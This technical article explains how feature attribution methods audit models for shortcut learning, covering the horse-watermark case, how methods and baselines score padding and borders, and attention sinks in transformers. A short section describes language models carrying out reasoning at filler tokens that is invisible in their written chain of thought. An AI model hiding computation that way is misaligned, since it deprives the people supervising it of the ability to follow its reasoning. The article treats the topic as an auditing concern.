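# Attribution on meaningless inputs as a warning sign of shortcut learning

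## Attribution, shortcuts and inputs that carry no meaning

Feature attribution methods score each part of a machine learning model's input by how much it contributed to a given output. Auditors use these scores to check whether the model bases its answers on sensible evidence. They treat it as a warning sign if a large share of the total score falls on parts that shouldn't matter, such as the blank border of a photograph or the symbols that pad out a short sentence. The model may be following an accidental cue in its training data, or it may be doing some of its computation in parts of the input that people don't usually examine.

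### Basic terms

The simplest models to audit in this way are classifiers, which take an input and choose a label from a fixed set, such as "horse" or "car" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. An image classifier works on pixels, while a language model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that software splits a text into before the model processes it. Some tokens don't stand for any word. Special tokens mark structure, such as the start of a text or the boundary between two passages, and padding tokens fill unused places.

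Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe attribution on text as an algorithm that computes a contribution score ψᵢ for each token xᵢ. On images the scores belong to pixels. Methods differ in how they arrive at the numbers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and works backwards: each neuron hands the relevance it received down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed, until all of it has reached the pixels. The scores then add up to the output,

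Σₚ Rₚ = f(x),

where f(x) is the model's score for the label and Rₚ is the part of it that pixel p accounts for. Other methods measure change against a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. All the scores for one input make up an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap. The attribution share of a region is the fraction of the total that falls there, with minus signs ignored.

An attribution map can be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses, and still look wrong to a user. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on class activation maps (a kind of heatmap), gives the example of a tumour detector whose training X-rays carry a small cross at the bottom whenever there is a tumour. The model will learn the cross. A map that highlights the cross is therefore faithful, but a user who expected to see the tumour may call it a bad map.

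The cross is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location instead of shape. An ordinary test set cannot reveal the shortcut because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same cue.

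*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition. Input features are relevant if they matter for solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Separating the correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it is useful because two models can train on much the same flawed images and only one of them may learn the shortcut.

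### The horse classifier

The case that made this warning sign famous comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image patches statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model, and the other was a deep neural network. Their average precision (a standard accuracy measure for detection) on horses was almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

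In the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider. For some horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's relevance lay mostly on a small line of text in the lower left corner, which was a source tag, or copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse images carried one. The benchmark's makers had collected their images automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures in particular often came with a watermark. Researchers had used the images for most of a decade without noticing the tags.

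Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

They called such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his trainer, whose body language unintentionally gave away the answer, and that Hans answered correctly as long as he could see someone who knew the answer.

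### Three kinds of uninformative input

The source tag is an uninformative input, meaning a part of the input that should not bear on the right answer. An input can be uninformative in this sense and still predict the label in a particular dataset. In PASCAL VOC, the tag was quite predictive of horses, which is why a model could exploit it. There are three kinds of uninformative input, and a high attribution share is more suspicious on some than on others.

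Language models process texts in batches, with meaningless padding tokens added to make the shorter texts as long as the longest. The software should mask these tokens so that they have no effect. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* that implementation errors can leave padding unmasked, and they found that even a little unmasked padding shifts the internal representations of models in three open families. Attribution on padding may therefore simply indicate a software bug.

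Padding can also carry unintended information. The number of padding tokens depends on the length of the text, and length can predict the label. Du and colleagues note that in datasets for natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the second sentence is shorter on average when it follows than when it does neither. Padding can have a similar effect in images. The neural network that had ignored the horse tags needed square pictures, so its developers filled the gaps by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge. In pictures of aeroplanes, this often produced smooth strips of blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat these strips as evidence of an aeroplane, and that its aeroplane score fell sharply when they filled the gaps with random noise instead.

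Other inputs, such as separators between passages and boilerplate, have content that is irrelevant to the task. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a text classifier that distinguished postings about atheism from postings about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out texts, partly by using words from the message headers. One of these words, "Posting", appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class.

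Hospital markers in X-rays can provide a similar shortcut. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, and its appearance differs between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia ranks above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third.

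Image background is the hardest kind of input to judge because it is weakly informative. Cows, for example, stand on grass more often than on beaches. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained models on pictures with the object removed, and the models still chose the correct class out of nine around 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the effect of background on 35 models trained on ordinary, complete images. Moving objects onto a neutral background lowered accuracy by about 12–16 percentage points. With the object painted out instead, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, far above chance for a benchmark with a thousand classes.

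Whether such reliance is a fault depends on what the user wants the model to do, which a heatmap can't show. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the user wants the model to go by the bird's own characteristics, even though the correlation also holds outside the dataset. But if the user wants the birds sorted by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the plumage is a distraction.

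### From the map to the verdict

An auditor who sees high attribution on a source tag and concludes that the model has learned a shortcut has made two inferences, either of which can be wrong. The auditor first infers from the tag's high attribution share that the model depends on the tag, then infers that this dependence is a shortcut because the tag should not matter.

We cannot infer what a model depends on from an attribution map if the attribution method responds more to the image than to the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the training data a translucent watermark appeared mostly on dogs, in another it appeared equally often on both, and in a third it was absent. Five attribution methods gave watermarked pixels roughly twice the average attribution in all three cases, even in the networks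 trained without watermarks, which cannot have learned the watermark as a sign of "dog". Bright, sharp-edged structure seems to be enough to produce high attribution. In language models, attention sinks (tokens with little content that receive a very large share of the attention) raise a related doubt.

This result bears on the horse case because Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings that had highlighted the photographer's tag. The heatmap alone was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and the main support for the conclusion comes from cutting and pasting tags. Salience cannot explain everything about that case, however, since the neural network's map stayed on the horse even though the tag was just as visible. Even this comparison is slightly confounded, because Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the two models' maps with different variants of LRP.

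A model can have a good reason to use an input that is unrelated to the label, so its dependence on that input doesn't prove that it has learned a shortcut. One example is what statisticians call a suppressor, an input that is unrelated to the label but helps remove noise from another input that is related to it. Suppose the label depends on a quantity z, and the model sees x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where n is pure noise. The best possible model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly. If z = 1 and n = 3, the two inputs contribute +4 and −3, so x₂ receives 3/7 of the total absolute attribution, or 43%. A model that ignored x₂ would do worse. A watermark across a dog's face can also be a suppressor, because a network that detects the watermark can correct for its effect on the pixels underneath.

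### False alarms and misses

The sign can thus appear in a model that relies on no shortcut (a false alarm) or be absent from a model that relies on one (a miss). To count these errors, researchers need independent knowledge of what the model relies on, which they get by editing inputs or by planting a shortcut in the training data.

| | The model relies on a shortcut | The model does not rely on a shortcut |
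|---|---|---|
| **High attribution on the uninformative input** | Correct warning: the Fisher vector model and the horse tag | False alarm: watermarks in Clark and colleagues' networks that had trained without any |
| **Low attribution on the uninformative input** | Miss: the sheep classifier described below | Correct all-clear: the neural network and the horse tag |

The sheep classifier comes from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025). The experimenters added a red patch to training pictures of sheep, and the model soon learned to identify sheep by the patch. It then classified a sheep without a patch as a cow. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, could not show the reason for this error because the patch was not in that picture.

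The check can also miss shortcuts in meaningful parts of the input. Du and colleagues describe language models that tend to answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains a word such as "never" or "no". Checking padding and separators would not reveal this shortcut, because the words it relies on are ordinary and meaningful. In X-rays, Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that on average about 36 of them were enough to identify one of the hospitals with at least 95% certainty, so a model can identify the hospital without the metal token.

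An all-clear covers only the cue and the class that the auditor examined. For example, the network that passed the check for horse tags also used blue strips around aeroplanes as a cue.

### Hidden computation is a different matter

Attribution on empty tokens can also raise the suspicion that a model is doing reasoning that its text doesn't show, which is a separate problem from relying on bad cues. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who supervise them read it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines invisible reasoning as computation that affects the result but leaves no interpretable trace in the text. It can take place at filler tokens, such as a row of dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes the surface of these tokens as completely unrelated to the computation.

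A model with a shortcut gets answers right by relying on a cue that is bad evidence for them, and it will fail when the cue disappears, so its developers need better data. Hidden computation concerns where the model does its work, and it calls for a different remedy. A model that computes over a row of dots may be solving the problem properly, but its supervisors cannot follow how. A model can have both problems at once. However, a row of dots that is identical in every prompt cannot itself be a shortcut, because something that never varies cannot predict which answer is correct.

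## Measuring how much attribution falls on uninformative inputs

An auditor who suspects a shortcut or hidden computation starts by measuring the share of attribution that falls on uninformative inputs. That share depends heavily on how the auditor computes it. For the same model and image, standard methods can put 0%, 60% or even 100% of the attribution on a black border.

### The share and the enrichment ratio

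Let aᵢ be the attribution of the i-th pixel or token, and let P be the part under suspicion, such as the border. The attribution share of P is

share(P) = (sum of |aᵢ| over P) / (sum of |aᵢ| over the whole input).

Researchers have used similar measures for years. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines "relevance mass accuracy" as the relevance inside a mask around the correct object, divided by the total relevance in the image. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the fraction outside the mask as a "false positive attribution rate" for medical images. The name is a little misleading, because attribution outside the mask is false only if the model ignores those pixels. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a photograph of a cabbage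 butterfly, where pixels on the leaf also scored highly and may well have helped the model.

A large part of the input will usually have a large share. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a border 16 pixels wide covers 26.5% of the area, so a map that spread attribution evenly would put 26.5% on the border. The enrichment ratio corrects for size:

enrichment(P) = share(P) / (fraction of all pixels or tokens that lie in P).

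An enrichment ratio of 1 means that a part of the input receives as much attribution as its size would predict. Clark and colleagues found that watermarked pixels received roughly twice the average attribution, a ratio of about 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes a similar correction in XRAI, which divides the total attribution in each image region by the region's area.

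Auditors need both the share of attribution and the enrichment ratio. A 26% share on the border is not alarming when the ratio is 1, because the border also covers 26% of the image. A single pixel with 0.1% of the attribution has a ratio of 50 in an image of this size, but that is probably noise.

The result over many inputs also depends on whether we average the share for each input or pool the raw scores first. Suppose one image has a total absolute attribution of 10, with 1 on the border, and another has a total of 1, with 0.9 on the border. The shares are 10% and 90%, which average to 50%. Pooling the raw scores gives 1.9/11, or 17%, because the first image dominates the total. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) averages the per-image shares to prevent this.

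### What each method does with an empty input

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ. Let

f = 2x₁ + 3x₂,

where x₁ is the brightness of the object and x₂ the brightness of a border pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The image is (1, 0), a white object with a black border, and the output is 2. The model clearly depends on the border, since a white border would raise the output to 5.

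The plain gradient, aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how fast the output would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. The gradients here are 2 and 3, so the black border gets 60% of the attribution. An empty input can therefore score highly, which is correct if the goal is to find what the model would respond to.

However, the gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the curve has flattened, and its slope is only 0.034. This flattening, called saturation, can inflate the share of attribution that falls on an empty region. If we add a black border pixel with a weight of 0.1 to that function, the border gets 0.1/0.134, or about 75%, of the attribution at x = 1, although it can change the output by at most 0.1.

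**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the input's value, aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The scores are 2 and 0, and the border's share is 0%. An input of zero always scores zero, but preprocessing determines which inputs are zero. Many image models first subtract the average brightness, which makes black a negative number, so the same black border can score highly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, can also give zero-valued inputs a score of zero. Sarpong and Commey note that one common version of it reduces to gradient times input in a simple class of networks.

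**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues designed this method to deal with saturation. It starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the slope along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. On the saturated curve above, the method correctly returns 0.993.

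For a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so each score is the weight times the input's difference from the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 0 = 0, and the border gets 0%. With the baseline (0, 1), a black object with a white border, the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × (0 − 1) = −3, and the border gets 3/5, or 60%. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the output of 2 with 0, the output for an all-black image, while the second compares it with 3, the output for a white border alone.

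**Shapley values.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average change over all orders is its score:

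aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here d is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations, so software estimates the result from samples for most models.

An empty input's score depends on what the software puts in place of absent features. If it uses a single baseline, an input equal to the baseline scores zero, as with integrated gradients. If it draws replacements from other images, a black border can get a nonzero score because those images have different borders. If it estimates absent features from the present ones, using correlations in the data, it can give attribution to an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose f = x₁ and the data always have x₂ = x₁. Either feature alone is enough to predict the output, so each gets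 50% of the attribution.

**Occlusion** covers a part P of the input and records the change in output, a_P = f(x) − f(x with P covered). *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across an image to test whether a classifier was locating the object or using its surroundings. Covering a black border with black changes nothing, so the border scores zero. Covering it with white changes the output from 2 to 5, so it scores −3. Covering the white object with white also changes nothing, so the border then has all the attribution.

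| Method | Object's score | Border's score | Border's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 1) | 2 | −3 | 60% |
| Occlusion with black | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Occlusion with grey (0.5) | 1 | −1.5 | 60% |
| Occlusion with white | 0 | −3 | 100% |

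**Grad-CAM.** This method needs a convolutional network, which scans an image with many small filters, so it doesn't apply to the two-input model. Each filter produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the maps from the final convolutional layer to produce a coarse heatmap:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions.

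ReLU sets negative values to zero. The software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, so a thin border or a small tag may share a grid cell with its neighbours.

A more serious problem is that one weight αₖ applies to a whole feature map. For example, a map might have two positions, one that the rest of the network uses and one that it ignores, with filter responses of 1 and 3 and gradients of 2 and 0. The average gradient is 1, so the heatmap is (1, 3), and 75% of the attribution falls on the ignored position. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradient and response at each position separately, gives (2, 0).

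Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that this happens in trained networks. They built an image classifier whose later layers had no access to the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the final grid. Each grid cell draws on a wide area of the image, so only the bottom 24% of the image was completely hidden from those layers. The network's top five predictions still included the correct class for 87.0% of images on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. When they showed it pictures with one object in the visible part and another in the hidden part, Grad-CAM and several of its variants highlighted much of the hidden part.

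For a simpler network with random weights, they also proved a lower bound on the average Grad-CAM score of a hidden patch. The bound grows with the patch's brightness, and a completely black patch scores zero in that network. A watermark in the hidden area would be highlighted, so Grad-CAM can raise a false alarm about a watermark that the model cannot see.

### Padding as its own baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies each input's score by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so if an auditor uses padding as the baseline, padding always scores zero, whatever the model does with it. In the two-input example, changing the border's weight from 3 to 3,000 would leave its share at 0% with the baseline (0, 0). *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. Only the gradients depend on the model, and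 they are multiplied by zero when the input equals the baseline.

This happens in ordinary practice. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, uses a sequence of padding tokens as its baseline. That is reasonable for finding which medical codes raised the predicted risk, but it cannot show whether the model also used the padding. In the baseline for their translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues set the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) to zero for every token except the start and end markers. These markers were the same in the input and the baseline, so their attribution had to be zero.

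*Beyond Attention* (2026) computes attributions for a model of gut bacteria while holding each species' identity fixed. It explains that identity therefore scores zero "by construction", even though the gradients carry information about it. Similarly, *LIG* (2026) finds that a token used as its own reference makes zero contribution to itself.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and produces a model output near zero. They suggest a black image for object recognition and all-zero embeddings for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, average, padding and mask baselines on text and reported that the zero baseline was the most reliable. Its tests measured how well the scores identified the words that mattered to the output, but did not measure whether the scores detect reliance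 on padding.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which generate text from left to right never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information, so their behaviour near a baseline made of either may mean little. The model in that paper was trained with a mask token, which gives it a more natural baseline.

An audit of padding needs a baseline that differs from padding, preferably one the model was trained on. One option is to average over several baselines drawn from ordinary training inputs. If the software masks the padding correctly, the output doesn't depend on it, and integrated gradients will give it zero attribution under every baseline. A zero that persists when the baseline changes is therefore much better evidence that the model ignores padding than a zero from comparing padding with itself.

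No baseline is neutral in general. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) divides the credit equally, but the baseline (1, 0) gives it all to x₂, because only x₂ has changed. They argue that this dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers omit their baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. That seems right, but it means that a share of attribution has no definite meaning unless its baseline is stated.

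### Signs and embedding dimensions

The attribution share uses the absolute values of the scores. *Attribution Through the Decoder* does the same because its aim is to measure where the attribution falls, not which way it pushes the output. Other conventions can give very different answers. In the example with a white-border baseline, the scores are 2 and −3, with −3 belonging to the border. With absolute values, the border gets 60%. If we count only positive scores, it gets 0%. If we divide the signed score by the signed total, it gets −3/−1, or 300%.

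Signed percentages make more sense when a researcher wants to account for the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. That −3% could be the sum of large contributions that nearly cancel, such as +30% and −33%, in which case the other pairs' absolute share would be large.

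In text models, a token's embedding can have hundreds or thousands of numbers, called dimensions. Integrated gradients produces a score for each dimension, so the auditor also has to decide how to combine them into one score per token. Suppose a word has the scores (3, 1) and a padding token has (4, −4).

| How the dimensions are combined | Word | Padding | Padding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then take the absolute value | 4 | 0 | 0% |
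| Take absolute values, then add | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| Euclidean length (root of the sum of squares) | 3.16 | 5.66 | 64% |

The usual choice for integrated gradients is to add a token's values across its dimensions before taking the absolute value, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and *LIG* both do. This preserves completeness, meaning that the signed token scores still add up to the change in output. But a token with large positive and negative values can get a low score because they cancel. Taking absolute values first reveals such a token, but also counts noise that would otherwise have cancelled. The same problem arises when auditors combine the red, green and blue values of a pixel or merge pixels into patches. If the two orders give very different shares, the auditor should report both.

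### Whether the map depends on the model

A precise share of attribution on uninformative inputs is of little use if the map would look much the same for any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same under both tests can't reflect what the model has learned.

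Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed. So did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no trained model, produces pictures very similar to some attribution maps.

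When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and new maps dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the model's top layers. When they used absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the bird in the picture was still visible.

The attribution share uses absolute values, so the baseline affects it even in a model that has learned nothing. In a linear model with random weights, each pixel's expected absolute score is proportional to its distance from the baseline. For example, if a white border covers 20% of an image and the other pixels have an average brightness of 0.25, then with a black baseline the border contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the total and the other pixels contribute 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The border's expected share is about 50%, an enrichment ratio of 2.5.

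Later work has made the tests look less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise do very well on them, since two noise maps never resemble each other. They also found that randomising the top layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. Features that the lower layers don't respond to stay irrelevant, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they covered high-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation, which had failed the tests in 2018, did better than integrated gradients. They cite other researchers' finding that a method's result can change with the task.

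The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classification, the overlap between the top 10% of patches for one type of map fell to 0.109 after full randomisation, almost exactly chance level. Cosine similarity stayed at 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the weight test, but only to complement other evidence.

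A map can pass the tests and still be unfaithful. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues later showed that it highlights regions that the network cannot use. The weight test is still useful to auditors, who can recompute the attribution share on a network with random weights. If the share on the border hardly changes, the share is weak evidence about what the trained model has learned.

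### Explanatory inversion

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt, that a method may work backwards from the model's output and credit anything that happens to correlate with it. They call this explanatory inversion. They focus mainly on SHAP and LIME. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, changes parts of the input at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

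Tan and colleagues trained models on clean data and added a cue only at test time. For example, they trained a small network to tell circles from squares, then tested it on squares with a bright pixel in the top left corner. They also trained a text classifier to detect "apple" or "banana", then tested it on sentences where 95% of the positive cases also contained "peach". The models could not have learned these cues as shortcuts, so Tan and colleagues count any attribution on them as an error.

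They measure the problem with an inversion score,

IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2),

where R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output, and F measures how well the attributions match the effect of removing each feature. Higher scores are supposed to be worse.

| Method | Images: without cue | Images: with cue | Text: without cue | Text: with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
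| SHAP | 46.4% | 62.8% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| LIME | 53.8% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 44.0% | 54.4% | 62.3% | 68.0% |
| Occlusion | 45.6% | 58.4% | not tested | not tested |

The scores rose for every method, though LIME's rose only slightly on text. Tan and colleagues also propose a correction, Reproduce-by-Poking, which slightly perturbs each feature and reduces the attributions that are unstable. On average, it made the increase caused by the cue 1.8 percentage points smaller.

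These numbers are hard to interpret. The paper states in one passage that a higher R means less inversion, but its formula counts a higher R as more inversion. The formula also penalises correct attributions. In a linear model, integrated gradients changes exactly in step with the output, so R = 1 and the inversion score is at least 71% even if F is perfect.

The models also probably didn't ignore the added cues. Occlusion gives a cue a nonzero score only if covering it changes the output. Integrated gradients gives zero to any input that doesn't affect the output, yet it highlighted an added pixel in a photograph of a dog. The network must have responded to that pixel at some point between the baseline and the image. But a model can react to an unfamiliar bright spot without having learned it as a shortcut.

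The experiments support a narrower conclusion, consistent with Clark and colleagues' work on watermarks, that a conspicuous cue can attract attribution in a model that never trained on it. They don't show how often this happens in practice, and the inversion score is not an error rate.

### What a report of a share must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. For an attribution share, another person would need at least the following to repeat the measurement:

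- The model and the exact output, including the class and whether the output is a probability or a logit (the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities).
- The part P, how the auditor marked it, and what fraction of the pixels or tokens it covers.
- The method and its settings, such as the number of steps for integrated gradients, the number of samples for SHAP, or the layer for Grad-CAM.
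- The baseline or replacement value, in full, and whether any part of P equals it.
- The treatment of signs, and the order in which the auditor took absolute values and combined dimensions, colours or word fragments.
- The inputs, and whether the auditor averaged the shares or pooled the raw scores.
- The share on the same network with random weights.

The choice of output can change the result completely. Suppose a model has two classes with the logits 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₂, where x₂ is a border pixel. The border pixel gets 60% of the gradient of the first logit. But the class probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, 2x₁, so the border pixel gets 0% of their gradient.

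Default settings can also mislead. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) is unusually careful about its outputs, stating which methods used logits, which used probabilities, and how it handled words that the model splits into fragments. But for integrated gradients, it identifies the baseline only as a software package's default. For another method, it replaces every token in the baseline with token number 0, which is padding in some language models' vocabularies and an exclamation mark in others.

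Even measures with the same name may not be comparable. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses "attribution mass ratio" for two different measures and warns readers not to compare them.

A complete report can be short, as in this invented example: "We computed integrated gradients of the 'horse' logit in 300 steps, with the average training image as the baseline, and added the scores over colours before taking absolute values. The outer 16 pixels on each side cover 26.5% of the image. Over 500 test images, their average share of the attribution was 41%, an enrichment ratio of 1.5. With random weights, their share was 38%." The 41% would look like a warning on its own, but the 38% suggests that most of it comes from the images and the method rather than from anything the model has learned.

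## Why sound models also put attribution on empty inputs

A large attribution share on an empty input can accurately reflect what a trained model does without indicating a shortcut. Transformers, the design behind most current language models and many image models, put surplus attention on tokens with little content or use them to store information about the rest of the input. Convolutional networks use the edge of an image to locate things in it. Any model may also use an irrelevant input to cancel noise in a relevant one.

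### Attention sinks

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. The components that do the mixing are attention heads, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. A head compares a query vector qᵢ for token i with a key vector kⱼ for each token j that it can see, and converts the results into attention weights with a function called softmax:

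αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The head's output for token i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where the value vector vⱼ holds the information that the head copies from token j.

The weights for token i always sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there. Otherwise it puts the weight on the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the smallest value vector, so the head adds very little. Researchers call a token that takes up surplus attention this way an attention sink.

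Attention sinks are normal in language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence token.

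The attention sink depends largely on the token's position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of short texts. The average was 56%, and it stayed at 56% when they blanked out the first token's embedding. When they gave the first token the second token's position signal, the average fell to 1.7%.

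In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) trace the effect in newer models to the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it must put all its attention on itself. When they forced the 16th token to do the same, it became a sink too. In Llama 2 7B, the proportion of heads that gave it more than 30% of their attention on average rose from 0.7% to 84%. This effect appeared in all five models they tested, though it was much weaker in Mistral 7B.

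Researchers disagree about whether the heads that feed a sink do anything useful. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed single heads from three models and found that those with the most attention on the first token hardly affected accuracy. When they removed many such heads together, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Some of the heads removed at that ratio were evidently useful.

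Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, found that removing heads that attend mostly to the sink had no consistent effect on a model that handles video, audio and text. Two of these heads put 76% and 78% of their attention on the sink. Removing one raised the combined result on two tests by 1.36 points, while removing the other lowered it by 3.91 points. A head that puts most of its attention on the sink therefore isn't necessarily idle.

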